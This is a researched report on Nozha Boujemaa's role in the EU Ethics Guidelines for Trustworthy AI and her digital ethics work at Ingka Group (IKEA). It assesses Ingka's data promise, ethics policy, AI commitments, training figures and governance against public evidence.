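# Nozha Boujemaa's work on digital ethics and responsible AI at Ingka Group (IKEA)

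## Who is Nozha Boujemaa, and what was she hired to do at Ingka Group?

Nozha Boujemaa is a French computer scientist who helped write the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which an expert group of the European Commission published in April 2019. By October 2021 she had joined Ingka Group, which accounts for about 90% of IKEA's retail sales, to apply such principles there.

By then, governments, companies and campaign groups had issued many ethical principles for AI but had said far less about how an ordinary business should follow them. Boujemaa, who had helped develop the European principles, joined such a business. There is little public record of her time there, and much of it consists of conference speaker biographies.

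### From image search to AI policy

Boujemaa worked in engineering before she turned to ethics. Her field was image retrieval, the design of software that finds pictures in a large archive by what they show. For ten years she headed a research group on multimedia search at Inria, the French national institute for computer science and applied mathematics, and from 2010 to 2015 she directed Inria's research centre at Saclay, near Paris. In 2017 she founded DATAIA, an institute for research on data science, AI and society, and ran it until the end of 2018.

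These dates come from the Median Technologies (2018) press release announcing her next job. Median is a French company that analyses medical images, mainly for trials of cancer drugs. From January 2019 she was its chief science and innovation officer, responsible for a platform that searches scans for measurable signs of disease. In the release she spoke of a vision of AI that is "robust, trustworthy and at the service of human well-being". Five days later the Commission's group of experts, of which she was vice-chair, published a draft that used much the same vocabulary.

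### Her part in the Expert Group

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the Expert Group) in June 2018, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society. Boujemaa, then director of DATAIA, was one of them, according to Bdaily's *Université Paris-Saclay to advise EU on AI strategy* (2018). The Expert Group's job was to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for governments. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives the timetable in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The experts released a first draft of the guidelines on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments over six weeks, and published the final text on 8 April 2019.

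Accounts of what Boujemaa did in those months vary. She "led the development" of the guidelines according to the speaker profile in the OECD's *Nozha Boujemaa*, and "co-chaired" according to World Retail Congress' *Nozha Boujemaa*. The Expert Group described her role more narrowly. Its authorship note to the final guidelines lists her as vice-chair until 1 February 2019, coordinating this first document, and as a contributor to its content. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former president of Nokia, was the chair. Other members did the drafting as rapporteurs, including Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology industry's European association, who is listed as co-rapporteur for the assessment list in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). So it is fair to say that Boujemaa "led" the coordination of the work up to the draft, but "co-chaired" is imprecise. She gave up the vice-chair's post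 about a month after she started at Median and two months before the final text came out.

The gap matters a little, because the text changed in between. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) gave Trustworthy AI two components, an "ethical purpose", which included obeying the law, and technical robustness. The final version has three components, requiring AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. It also removed the duty to do good from the draft's five ethical principles, leaving respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand what a system does and why). The draft's ten requirements became seven, mostly by merging robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, human oversight with human autonomy, and non-discrimination with design for all. Only societal and environmental wellbeing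 had no counterpart among the ten.

### The seven requirements and the assessment list

The requirements are the easiest part of the guidelines for a company to use. The table gives their contents as Smuha lists them. The retail examples are illustrations and do not describe Ingka's systems.

| Requirement | What it includes | An example in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | A store manager can overrule the staff rota that the software proposes. |
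| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability | When a data feed breaks, the stock forecast reverts to a simpler method. |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | A room-planning app keeps photographs of a customer's home only as long as the design needs them. |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Customers can see that they are chatting with a machine. |
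| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias, accessibility, participation of those affected | Recruiters check whether a CV-sorting tool marks women down. |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | Before automating a call centre, the company works out what will happen to the jobs. |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress | A shopper whose order a fraud filter wrongly blocks can appeal to a person. |

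The guidelines cover a retailer even if it writes no software. They define "AI practitioners" as anyone who develops, deploys or uses AI systems, apart from consumers and other end users, so a chain that buys a chatbot from a supplier has duties of its own. The draft also called for practitioners to take particular care where one side holds more power or information than the other, such as between employers and employees or between businesses and consumers. A large retailer has both relationships. The experts accepted that risks differ, and gave the example that software that recommends songs is less sensitive than software that recommends a critical medical treatment. Much of what a furniture retailer does with AI is closer in sensitivity to recommending songs.

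The group added an assessment list in the last chapter, which breaks each of the seven requirements into questions for the teams that build or deploy a system. Smuha explains that the list was meant to help developers work out which concrete steps protect "human autonomy", and to help companies decide which measures to take for "transparency" when they put a system into use. In the draft, the group warned users to adapt the list to each case and not to treat it as a box-ticking exercise. Inside Privacy's *Two New Developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019) reported that a pilot phase began on 26 June 2019 so that organisations could try out the questions. The experts issued a revised list in July 2020.

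### The charge of "ethics washing"

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and one of the guidelines' rapporteurs, attacked them as soon as they appeared. In April 2019 he wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the process was a case of "ethics washing". He argued that industry cultivates ethical debate to buy time, distract the public and put off binding law. His main evidence was the treatment of the "red lines", the things Europe should never do with AI, which he and another member had been asked to set out. Their candidates included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. By his account, other members rejected the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and only a list of "critical concerns" remained. He also objected that, by his count, only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists.

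Smuha's summary supports his account of the wording. She lists lethal autonomous weapons, covert AI systems and the tracking of individuals as "critical concerns" that need careful consideration, which is much weaker than a prohibition. The softer phrase was already in the December 2018 draft, so it dates from the months when Boujemaa was coordinating the work. Her biographies do not mention the dispute or which side she took.

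Smuha defends the group by pointing to its purpose. The experts knew that a company could sign up to voluntary principles as an "empty PR-exercise", and they wrote the requirements and the assessment list to make that harder. But good intentions are weak evidence either way, and how other people later used the guidelines is better evidence. The OECD, the intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, built a framework for comparing tools that help to make AI trustworthy. According to its *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, one point of comparison is how far a tool serves the Commission's requirements. By the time the EU's AI law was close to adoption, funding programmes had started to demand trustworthy AI from applicants, according to *Beyond nice words*, an event notice from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

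The strongest reply is the EU AI Act of 2024, which makes it hard to argue that the 2019 guidelines kept binding rules away for good. Legislators cited the guidelines and their seven headings in the Act's preamble. They turned several of those headings, including human oversight, data governance and robustness, into legal duties for systems the Act classes as high-risk. They also banned social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but excluded military systems from the Act. The Act does not settle whether voluntary guidelines change what a company does.

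The law leaves most decisions about AI to the retailer. The EU AI Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk, but generally not product recommenders or stock forecasts. Data-protection and consumer law still apply to those systems. Beyond that, the company must decide for itself what it will and will not do with data, algorithms and AI. The rules it adopts are called digital ethics, a term that was in Boujemaa's job title at Ingka Group.

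### The job at Ingka Group

No source gives the date she joined. The OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2021) includes a membership list from March 2021 that still places her at Median Technologies. AISIS 2021's *Session 5* (2021), the programme for a conference panel on AI in daily life scheduled for 13 October 2021, lists her as a speaker with the title "Global Data & AI Ethics Manager, IKEA Retail (Ingka Group)". If the March list was up to date, she changed employers between March and October.

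Her later titles were more senior. The OECD's *Working Group on Tools & Accountability* lists her as Global Digital Ethics and Responsible AI Director. That page has no date, but the group finished its work in early 2023, and she probably held this title between the other two. By 9 February 2023, when she gave a talk on proof of trust in AI at the World AI Cannes conference, she was global vice-president for digital ethics and responsible AI. The promotions suggest that Ingka came to attach more weight to the work, but they may equally reflect her own standing. The titles don't show how many people worked for her or whom she reported to.

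It is also unclear exactly when she left Ingka. She left at some point in the fourteen months between the Cannes talk and 17 April 2024, when she was on the World Retail Congress programme as Global VP, AI Innovation and Trust, at Decathlon, the French sports retailer. She later became Decathlon's Digital Trust Officer, according to her undated OECD member profile, *Nozha Boujemaa*.

The fullest statement of what Ingka hired her to do is a phrase in the Cannes biography, which says she joined "to operationalize trustworthy AI principles". The profile for another OECD event, also titled *Nozha Boujemaa*, adds that the work extended across IKEA's retail operations in more than 30 countries. To operationalise a principle is to turn it into steps that somebody can carry out and somebody else can check. As an idea of what this involves inside an organisation, the Expert Group's draft guidelines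 of 2018 advised companies to train managers and developers, write Trustworthy AI into codes of conduct, set up a process for accountability, and record the trade-offs they make when two aims conflict, such as when correcting bias requires personal data that privacy rules would make unavailable. This is close to a job description for a head of digital ethics, but it came from the Expert Group, not Ingka. Conference organisers usually print what a speaker sends them, and neither biography mentions details that would show how much power the post carried, such as a budget or the right to stop a project.

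### Which IKEA?

Two separate groups use the IKEA brand, so readers who search for Boujemaa's work under that name will soon find other people's work. Inter IKEA Group owns the IKEA concept and franchises it to retailers. Ingka Group is the "largest Ikea franchisee holding company", according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Ingka Group and Ikea onboard with global initiative*. It runs shops and serves customers in 31 markets, by the count in Ingka Group's *IKEA retail unleashes AI revolution*.

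Ingka Group and Inter IKEA Group took up digital ethics at about the same time. In the summer of 2021, the range side of the business, which belongs to Inter IKEA Group, was recruiting specialists to run a digital ethics programme and give "consultancy style advice on ethical matters". The advertisement, IKEA's *Digital Ethicists* (2021), closed on 8 August. Boujemaa appears at Ingka two months later. In June 2022 Giovanni Leoni, who led global digital ethics at IKEA Range, gave a public lecture on Inter IKEA Group's approach to responsible AI, announced in Umeå University's *Values-led decision-making in the age of AI* (2022). The values-led method of decision-making he presented belongs to Inter IKEA Group, and there is no sign that Boujemaa contributed to it.

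Event organisers added to the confusion by listing her employer only as "IKEA". "Ingka" or "IKEA Retail" next to a name indicates her side of the business, and "Inter IKEA" or "Range" indicates Leoni's.

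## What did Boujemaa say a company must do to make its AI trustworthy?

Boujemaa's fullest public answer is a short article on Ingka Group's website, dated 18 November 2022. In it she argued that a company must earn trust, and said IKEA would set goals for the whole business, build them into its data platform, run a trial in customer service and work with other organisations. The article is about digital technologies in general and mentions AI only in her job title, though it does use the phrase "algorithmic trustworthiness".

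### Four steps for IKEA

Boujemaa was responding to *Earning Digital Trust*, a report the World Economic Forum had released three days earlier. The Forum is the Geneva organisation that hosts the yearly Davos meeting of business and political leaders. She sat on the steering committee of the Forum's Digital Trust initiative, so she was recommending work she had helped oversee.

In *Nozha Boujemaa shares her views on WEF Digital Trust Report*, Boujemaa (2022) wrote that people were losing trust in digital technology even as it reached into nearly every part of their lives. She thought leadership from business and government was vital, but that companies, policymakers, civil society and individuals should all "call out misuse" and help to find solutions. This is a lot to ask of individuals, who can only call out a misuse of their data if they find out about it.

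For IKEA she listed four steps:

1. Set business-wide goals for "human-centric data and algorithmic trustworthiness", so that IKEA is open with customers about how it collects and uses data.
2. Build these capabilities into the foundations of Ingka Group's data platform, the shared system that supplies data to the company's software.
3. Construct a proof of concept (a small trial of whether an idea works) for customer-service support, with data observability and traceability. The aims were to master the responsible use of customer data and to make the business more efficient.
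4. Work with other businesses and organisations, such as the Forum's steering committee, on the responsible use of technology.

The second step is the most distinctive, and it fits her engineering background. A rule built into a shared platform applies to every team that uses the platform, whereas each team can interpret published goals as it likes. For example, if the platform stores the origin of each piece of data, the team building a delivery chatbot gets that record without asking for it.

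Boujemaa gave few details about any of the four steps. She gave no targets or deadlines and did not say who would be responsible for a missed goal. She also gave no start date, scale or result for the customer-service trial, so the article shows that Ingka was planning or building one but not whether it worked.

It is also hard to separate her views from her employer's. The World Economic Forum (2022) quoted her in its press release as saying "Trust must be earned, and we see it as a collective effort". Her later article repeats that sentence and most of the rest of the quotation, and "we" refers to IKEA. The main judgements she gave as her own were that the Forum's report could be a milestone and that the responsibility did not lie with leaders alone.

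### What the World Economic Forum meant by digital trust

The Forum launched the Digital Trust initiative in 2021 and brought together more than 60 experts in fields such as privacy, cybersecurity, law and technology ethics. It wrote the report with the consultancies Accenture, KPMG and PwC. They defined digital trust as people's expectation that digital technologies and the organisations providing them will protect everyone's interests and uphold society's values.

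Digital trust is a state of mind among customers and citizens, whereas the Expert Group's Trustworthy AI describes the system itself. A company could raise digital trust with a good advertising campaign without changing its software. The Forum's answer was that leaders must make decisions that are "worthy of trust", a phrase quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a former IBM executive who summarised the report on his blog.

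To guide those decisions, the World Economic Forum set three goals: security and reliability; accountability and oversight; and inclusive, ethical and responsible use. It then named eight "dimensions" that executives can control to pursue these goals. The table compares the dimensions with the seven requirements of the Ethics Guidelines. The definitions of the dimensions come from the Forum's follow-up paper, *Measuring Digital Trust* (2023).

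| The Forum's dimension | Meaning | Closest requirement in the Ethics Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Security of systems and data against unauthorised access and damage | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Prevention of emotional, physical or psychological harm | Technical robustness and safety |
| Transparency | Honesty and clarity about digital operations | Transparency |
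| Interoperability | Systems can exchange information without undue restriction | None |
| Auditability | The organisation and outsiders can check what it did | Accountability |
| Redressability | People whom technology has harmed can obtain recourse | Accountability |
| Fairness | Awareness of unequal effects, and an aim of just outcomes | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Privacy | People's control over their personal information, or its confidentiality | Privacy and data governance |
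| None | People can make informed decisions and oversee AI systems | Human agency and oversight |
| None | Care for society, democracy and the environment | Societal and environmental wellbeing |

The Forum's list has no dimension for human agency and oversight. One of its goals uses the word "oversight", but there it means that the organisation assigns responsibilities and checks that people follow the rules, not that a person can overrule a machine. A retailer could therefore do well on all eight dimensions with a chatbot that no employee can correct, at least until a customer complains. The list also has no separate dimension for society or the environment, though the Forum mentions both in its description of responsible use.

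The Ethics Guidelines do not include interoperability. The Forum counts a person's ability to move their own data as part of interoperability. That ability would matter to a customer who wanted to take a saved kitchen plan to another shop.

The report also contains a four-stage roadmap. First, a company's leaders commit to the programme, based on a business case that explains the benefits for the company's strategy, reputation and values. Boujemaa's summary of this stage includes a cost/benefit analysis "to gain the backing of key stakeholders". Second, the company compares its current abilities with the framework's requirements and plans how to close the gaps. Third, it changes its people, processes and technology through training, new policies and new tools. Finally, it monitors the programme to keep it effective as it becomes part of ordinary business.

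Her steps for IKEA cover only part of this route. Setting goals belongs to the first stage, and the data platform and the customer-service trial belong to the third. She did not mention an assessment of Ingka's gaps or a plan for monitoring the programme itself. Data observability would monitor for faulty data but would not show whether Ingka was keeping its promises.

### A disputed delivery

Boujemaa did not define traceability or observability. Data traceability usually means being able to follow a piece of data from its source through every change and use. Data observability usually means continuously monitoring data in use, so that staff notice when it goes missing, becomes outdated or changes unexpectedly. The invented example below illustrates both, but Ingka's own system may work differently.

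On Monday at 16:10 a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether her wardrobe will still arrive on Tuesday morning. The chatbot answers yes. She takes the morning off work and nothing comes. When she complains, the chatbot replies that the carrier has moved the delivery to Thursday and that the shop owes her no compensation. She disputes this, and an employee investigates:

1. The employee opens the conversation log, which shows what the customer asked, what the chatbot answered and when. Nobody has to rely on her memory.
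2. A record attached to the answer shows that the chatbot took the delivery time from the company's data platform. It also shows which versions of the software and the compensation policy were in use.
3. The employee follows the delivery time back to its source. The carrier changed it at 14:02, but the platform had last copied the carrier's schedule at noon, so the chatbot used a copy that was four hours old.
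4. The employee then follows the same copy forward and finds 60 other customers who received answers from it that afternoon. The company now knows whom else it may have misinformed.

Traceability allows this reconstruction only after the harm, while observability might have prevented the dispute. If the carrier's schedule normally arrives every half hour, a monitor would have raised an alarm soon after 12:30. The company could then have stopped the chatbot from quoting delivery times, or passed customers to a person, until the schedule was up to date.

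Neither would settle the dispute. The records show that the company gave the customer wrong information, but not whether it may fairly refuse to compensate her for relying on it. That is a question about the company's policy, which could be unfair even if the records were perfect. The customer also needs a way to reach someone with the authority to grant her a refund or voucher. She may never see the records unless the company chooses to show them to her or the law requires it to.

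The records would be less useful if the AI were at fault. If the platform held the right delivery time but the chatbot generated a false one, as language models sometimes do, the employee would find the mismatch but not its cause. Since the logs contain personal data, the company would also have to decide how long to keep them. Keeping them longer makes old disputes easier to resolve but gives customers less privacy.

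### Her steps and the OECD's tools

When she wrote the article, Boujemaa was also involved in the OECD's effort to put principles into practice. The OECD lists her as a former co-chair of its working group on implementing trustworthy AI, with Andrea Renda of the think tank CEPS and Barry O'Brien of IBM. But when the group's framework for comparing tools came out in June 2021, she was an ordinary member and one of the framework's many contributors. The co-chairs at the time came from the US State Department, Microsoft and IBM.

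The group started with a survey in June 2020. As the OECD describes it, organisations submitted 75 initiatives, about half of them from private companies, and the experts carried out 254 reviews. They found the submissions too varied to compare. Some were methods that other organisations could reuse, while others merely described a use of AI, such as detecting fraud. The group therefore limited the framework to reusable tools, which it divided into three types:

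- Technical tools deal with problems such as bias, unexplained results and weak security in the system itself. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, is free software with about 70 measures of bias.
- Process tools, which the OECD also calls procedural, guide how people develop and manage a system. They include governance frameworks, risk management and codes of conduct. A Danish test for companies has six questions on bias and six on transparency.
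- Educational tools inform or train people who work with AI or whom it affects. One is *Elements of AI*, a free Finnish online course for the general public.

Some of Boujemaa's steps fit these types better than others. Business-wide goals are a process tool, and the data platform is a technical one. The customer-service trial is also mostly technical, although the OECD counts documenting data as a process. The trial would meet the OECD's definition of a tool only if Ingka shared the design in a form that others could reuse. Working with other organisations is closest to education, but Boujemaa was thinking of what businesses in general understand about responsible technology.

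She did not list training for the employees who would buy, build or overrule AI systems, though the Expert Group's 2018 draft had recommended it. The article was short, and Ingka may still have offered such training.

The framework can help a company find a tool but not judge whether it works, because the OECD did not assess the tools' quality. The OECD covered seven tools in detail as examples, and representatives of the organisations that made them classified them. The four from private companies (LinkedIn, Google, IBM and Microsoft) had no means of enforcement, while the other three had some. The OECD built the framework around its own AI principles and added just one of the Expert Group's seven requirements, human agency and oversight, which the Forum's dimensions leave out.

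### Talks and interviews

Besides the panel of October 2021, Boujemaa was on the programme of at least four events:

- On 13 December 2022 she was a speaker at a roundtable on AI, part of the OECD's *Digital Ministerial* (2022). Other speakers came from Amazon Web Services, the World Privacy Forum and the Partnership on AI, according to a fellow panellist's profile, the OECD's *Marc-Etienne Ouimette*. The event website has a section for replays of that day, which may include the roundtable.
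- On 9 February 2023 she had a 25-minute keynote slot at World AI Cannes, entitled "How to Build Proof of Trust in AI?". Only the title is public.
- On 27 March 2023 she was on a panel at an OECD conference on AI and work, with Renda as moderator. The programme from the OECD (2023) warns that if different countries' and organisations' risk frameworks do not work together, trustworthy AI will be more expensive and harder to enforce. The session was also to present the OECD's online catalogue of tools.
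- On 17 April 2024, by then at Decathlon, she joined a panel on what retailers should find exciting about AI, what they should fear and what they should plan for. The programme entry is the World Retail Congress' *AI in Retail* (2024).

A blog post about the congress, *Unpacking the Future of Retail* (2024), credits her with explaining how AI can transform the customer's experience. That emphasis may reflect her new job at Decathlon, where, according to an undated speaker biography, she led research on generative AI for customer experience. There appear to be no public transcripts of the four talks, and no published interviews with her in French or from 2025 and 2026.

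### Does the approach serve the people affected?

Large companies helped to write the framework that Boujemaa recommended, and its roadmap starts with a business case. A company that follows the framework might therefore work on its reputation and neglect the people its systems affect. Metzinger similarly complained of "ethics washing" in the Ethics Guidelines.

The Forum's later papers partly support this worry. The World Economic Forum's *Digital Trust Initiative* (2023) is a briefing on how to win executives over. It lists benefits such as an advantage over competitors and lower costs for obtaining customers' consent to the use of their data, with preferences that become "stickier". It says companies may also improve regulators' opinion of them and gain "mitigating factors" in future investigations. Lasting consent is useful to the company, but it is good for customers only if they would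 still agree once they understood what the company does with their data.

The Forum's proposal for measuring progress has a similar problem. Its 2023 paper on measurement proposes that a company gauge its progress towards the three goals by asking customers about their satisfaction, confidence and loyalty, and by tracking whether they keep using its services. A company could therefore improve its score for "accountability and oversight" by becoming more popular. The Forum recognised this risk. It acknowledged that perception can differ from reality, and added a question about whether customers understand where their data goes, to identify people who trust without understanding. Separate measures cover the company's internal procedures.

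Boujemaa did not write either paper. Both were published after her article, and the IKEA employee thanked in them is Vera Heitmann. But her article contains some of the same commercial reasoning, such as the hope that the customer-service trial would make operations more efficient.

A business case is defensible, since a head of digital ethics needs a budget and some executives respond only to commercial arguments. The Forum's briefing also lists benefits to society, including health and safety, and encourages companies to look beyond tangible harms such as identity theft.

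Consumers International, a federation of 200 consumer groups in more than 100 countries, also joined the initiative. Its director-general, Helena Leurent, said it called on companies "to inform and empower consumers". Compact's *A global framework for digital trust*, an article about KPMG's part in the project, also names the Red Cross as a participant. Both organisations could raise objections, but it is unclear what they changed. The Forum's press release quotes one consumer advocate and five company executives.

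Auditability and redressability are a better defence. If outsiders can check a company's conduct, its reputation has to reflect that conduct, and if customers can obtain redress, the company has to make up for some of its mistakes. Yet the Forum's measures of redressability are mostly about customer support: self-service, several ways to get in touch, set procedures for escalating complaints, and regular reviews of recurring problems. They would show that the customer with the missing wardrobe could reach somebody, but not that she received anything. The measures of auditability cover how well a company plans its audits and fixes the problems they find, but not whether it publishes the results. The framework is voluntary, and the Forum acknowledges in its briefing that no regulation requires companies to adopt it.

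The criticism is partly right. The business case is strongest where customers notice how a company treats them and can shop elsewhere. It is much weaker for a job applicant rejected by software or a warehouse worker whose shifts it sets, because neither can switch to a competitor as a customer can. Boujemaa promised transparency "towards customers" and did not discuss employees or applicants as people technology might harm. The EU AI Act does cover applicants, regardless of whether trust is good for business.

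## What rules and governance did Ingka Group adopt, and what can be credited to her?

Ingka Group gave users of its app more control over their data in 2020, introduced a digital ethics policy in June 2022, announced six AI commitments in October 2023, and set up an inventory of its AI systems in the year to August 2025. Boujemaa probably had a large part in the policy, because digital ethics was her job at the time. The data controls came before her time, and the inventory came after it.

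### The Customer Data Promise

Barbara Martin Coppola, then Ingka's chief digital officer, launched the Customer Data Promise on 30 January 2020, before Boujemaa joined. Ingka Group (2020) described it as a first step towards a set of principles for using data. Martin Coppola said companies had long collected customer information "because they could", and that the question now was whether they should.

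IKEA's data promise took the form of new controls in its app, according to RetailWire's *IKEA makes a data promise to its customers* (2020). New users saw an opening screen with an invitation to "decide how your data works" and an explanation of the benefits of sharing data, and they could choose to share none. A blue line at the bottom of the screen opened a panel showing which data IKEA was using at that moment. In a more detailed panel, customers could control how IKEA used their browsing history, purchases and favourites, and how long it kept their data.

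Ingka planned to release the controls in April 2020 in France, the Netherlands, the UK, Ireland and Spain. *IKEA invests in data ethics*, by Linkomies, also lists Canada in the first phase, and Sweden, Japan, the United States and China in the second. The controls had reached 11 countries by the time of Ingka Group's *Annual Summary & Sustainability Report FY20*, which covers the financial year ending in August 2020. Customers could also switch off content personalised from their browsing or purchases, which gave them some control over an algorithm as well as their data.

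The controls covered only part of what IKEA did with data. DataEthics.eu, a Danish think tank, had commented on the design at a workshop in Davos. In *IKEA Gives Users Big Promises on Privacy and Data Ethics* (2020), it praised the app but complained that IKEA's Swedish website was still full of tracking cookies that shared data with other companies. It also pointed out that data ethics includes the treatment of employees' data. Vera Heitmann of Ingka's public affairs team had identified seven areas that the company still had to analyse and change.

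RetailWire quoted an advertising executive as saying that IKEA had "little to lose" compared with Amazon or Walmart, which need customer data for their advertising businesses. IKEA therefore gives up less by making the promise, but the controls are just as useful to customers.

### When did Ingka adopt its first Digital Ethics Policy?

Published accounts give three different years for the policy. Ingka Group's own page, *How IKEA is approaching AI for the benefit of all* (2023), gives 2020. Two trade-press versions of the same announcement, Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Ikea stores owner Ingka Group makes commitment ...* and Insight DIY's *How IKEA Is Approaching AI For The Benefit Of All*, give 2022. Kelly (2024), in *IKEA's approach to delivering ethical AI for all* on Virgin's website, gives 2019. If 2019 or 2020 is right, the policy predates Boujemaa's arrival at Ingka.

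Ingka's annual reports indicate that it adopted its digital ethics policy in 2022. In its FY20 report, finished after 18 November 2020, the company was still "taking steps to develop data ethics principles", which rules out 2019 and all but the last few weeks of 2020. The summary of ethics and integrity in *Data and Progress FY21* covers code of conduct training, supplier checks and privacy training, but no digital ethics policy. In its FY22 report, Ingka announced that it had introduced "a new Ingka Group Policy on Digital Ethics & Responsible AI" in June 2022. It said the policy was in line with the Ethics Guidelines, the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI and UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. UNESCO adopted its recommendation in November 2021, so Ingka could not have finished the policy in this form in 2019 or 2020.

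An earlier document may still have existed, since Ingka called the 2022 policy "new" rather than its first and said its commitment built on "previous work". Alternatively, the 2020 date may loosely refer to the Customer Data Promise. But the policy Ingka describes in its annual reports dates from June 2022, eight months after Boujemaa first appeared on a conference programme as Ingka's data and AI ethics manager.

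### What the policy requires

The policy commits Ingka to ensuring that its algorithmic systems "go beyond legal compliance", are trustworthy and reflect the company's values. By the time of Ingka Group's FY25 report, a more detailed rule accompanied the policy. According to the report, the policy and rule together cover human dignity and agency; fairness, equity and inclusiveness; privacy and the trustworthiness of data; transparency; sustainability; and technical robustness and safety.

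That list matches six of the seven requirements in the Ethics Guidelines and omits accountability. Kelly lists accountability among the policy's commitments, and the rule assigns responsibilities inside the company, but neither summary mentions redress for customers.

Ingka expanded its digital ethics team in FY22 and began recruiting specialists in data, algorithms and ethics to put the policy into effect. In its FY23 report, Ingka said the team had met more than 600 company leaders to explain the policy, tested a tool for assessing the risks of new technologies, and developed training on AI. Boujemaa's November 2022 article covered neither training nor risk assessment, but her team worked on both in FY23. Ingka did not report the results of the risk tool trial. It acknowledged that the pace of technological change made the policy hard to apply.

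### The stance of October 2023

On 5 October 2023 Ingka announced its Digital Ethics and AI stance, a list of six public commitments. The announcement quotes Parag Parekh, one of two chief digital officers at the time, and does not name Boujemaa, who may already have left the company.

Ingka also described an AI Task Force, created earlier in 2023, with members from the Digital Ethics and Responsible AI team, the digital department, legal, human resources and public affairs. Its job was to ensure that every AI project followed the company's ethical guidelines. Ingka did not say whether the Task Force could stop a project, and did not mention it by name in the digital trust and digital ethics chapters of its later annual reports.

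The table sets each commitment against the evidence that would show Ingka had kept it.

| Commitment | Evidence that would show it | What Ingka's annual reports contain |
|---|---|---|
| Be clear and open about how AI interacts with people | A public list of the AI systems that customers deal with | Mention of an internal inventory, but no list |
| Assess the effect of AI on jobs, and retrain staff where needed | The assessments, and what happened to the staff affected | An account of retraining in customer support |
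| Run a company-wide AI and data education programme | The share of staff trained, and what they learned | The number of people trained |
| Use AI to help reach the 2030 climate goal | Emissions that AI helped to avoid | Total emissions |
| Ensure that AI does not harm the planet | The energy that AI uses | Energy use by type of building |
| Build a structure for accountable decisions about AI | The number of systems reviewed, changed or stopped | A description of the structure |

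The claim about climate looks the weakest. Ingka called AI "a deciding factor" in reaching its 2030 climate goal. Emissions from Ingka's own operations and the energy it buys fell from about 449,000 tonnes in FY16 to 100,000 in FY25, but more than nine-tenths of that fall came from purchased energy, where Ingka has switched largely to renewable electricity. Emissions from home deliveries, which route-planning software might reduce, rose by 14% between FY23 and FY25. They might have risen faster without AI, but Ingka has not published an estimate of the difference.

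### Jobs

Ingka's main evidence on jobs is Billie, a chatbot that answers many of the simple questions customers used to ask staff. In its FY23 report, the company said this freed its 8,500 customer-support workers for more skilled tasks. It had retrained them in areas such as remote interior design, online sales and solving complex problems.

This is a real and large example of retraining, but Ingka did not say how many people worked in customer support before Billie, how many moved into design or sales, or whether their pay changed. Ingka says it "always" assesses the effect of AI on jobs, but its annual reports contain no such assessment.

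Ingka Group's workforce fell from about 177,000 in FY22 to 162,000 in FY24, according to its FY24 report. Ingka closed its 17 Russian stores in mid-2022, which could account for much of the fall. The involuntary turnover rate also fell, from 10.4% to 8.6%. The lower rate is some evidence against mass redundancies, but a company-wide figure would not reveal cuts in a single department.

Ingka has meanwhile dropped two targets that would have helped outsiders check its progress. Until FY24 it had a target for retraining staff, starting with customer service, facilities and stores. It replaced this with a target that at least 80% of employees should feel they had good opportunities to develop their skills. The result that year was 71.8%, down from 74.3% in FY22. In FY25 Ingka withdrew that target too and stopped publishing the survey, saying that the questions changed too often for fair comparison.

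### Training

Ingka's page gives a target of training "over 30,000" employees in AI in 2024. Retail Technology Innovation Hub and Kelly both give the target as 3,000.

Ingka reported that 11,062 people had taken its training on digital ethics and responsible AI between FY23 and August 2025, including 6,886 in the last of those years. That means 4,176 had taken it by August 2024, with four months of 2024 left. This was well above a target of 3,000 but only about 14% of 30,000, and a year later Ingka had still reached only 37% of the larger number. The smaller target seems more likely, since Kelly repeated it five months after the announcement and it is much closer to what Ingka achieved, although the larger one is still on Ingka's website.

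The 11,062 people counted as trained in AI are about 7% of the workforce, while nearly 125,000 employees completed a compulsory course on handling information in FY25. Not every employee needs AI training, so a better measure would be the share of people trained among those who build, buy or rely on AI. Ingka already reports a similar measure for anti-bribery training. In FY25 it identified 16,399 employees in sensitive jobs and reported that 81% had completed the course, up from 58% a year before.

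Ingka made one part of the AI training compulsory for employees who want to use My AI Portal, a generative AI tool that the company began to introduce in FY25. This requirement may have increased the number of staff who took the training. The EU AI Act may also have contributed, because its duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they work with took effect in February 2025, halfway through the financial year.

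In November 2025 Ingka Group announced that the European Commission had featured it in a repository of good practice in AI literacy. Ingka had supported the repository's development. The listing is outside recognition of the programme, but it does not measure what employees learned.

### Governance after Boujemaa left

In FY24 Ingka introduced its Group Rule on Digital Ethics, which sets out who is responsible for what and restricts some uses of AI. The company also brought together its data, technology, legal, privacy and risk departments to prepare for the EU AI Act, and trained 649 senior leaders to discuss responsible AI with their teams.

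The largest changes came in FY25, when Boujemaa was already at Decathlon. Ingka set up an inventory of its AI systems and models, with a process for classifying and reducing their risks. An "AI adoption and governance team" now leads this work. Its name suggests that the same people both promote and oversee AI. They may hear about projects early enough to change them, but may also find it awkward to block a tool they are supposed to promote. Ingka has not explained whether the older Digital Ethics and Responsible AI team became part of the new one.

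Ingka also banned several uses of AI that the EU AI Act allows but classes as high-risk. Of the measures in its reports, this is the clearest example of digital ethics going beyond what the law requires. A retailer is most likely to use high-risk AI to hire or manage staff, so the bans may protect job applicants and employees. Ingka did not name the banned uses in its annual report, so it is hard for applicants to tell whether a ban applies to them.

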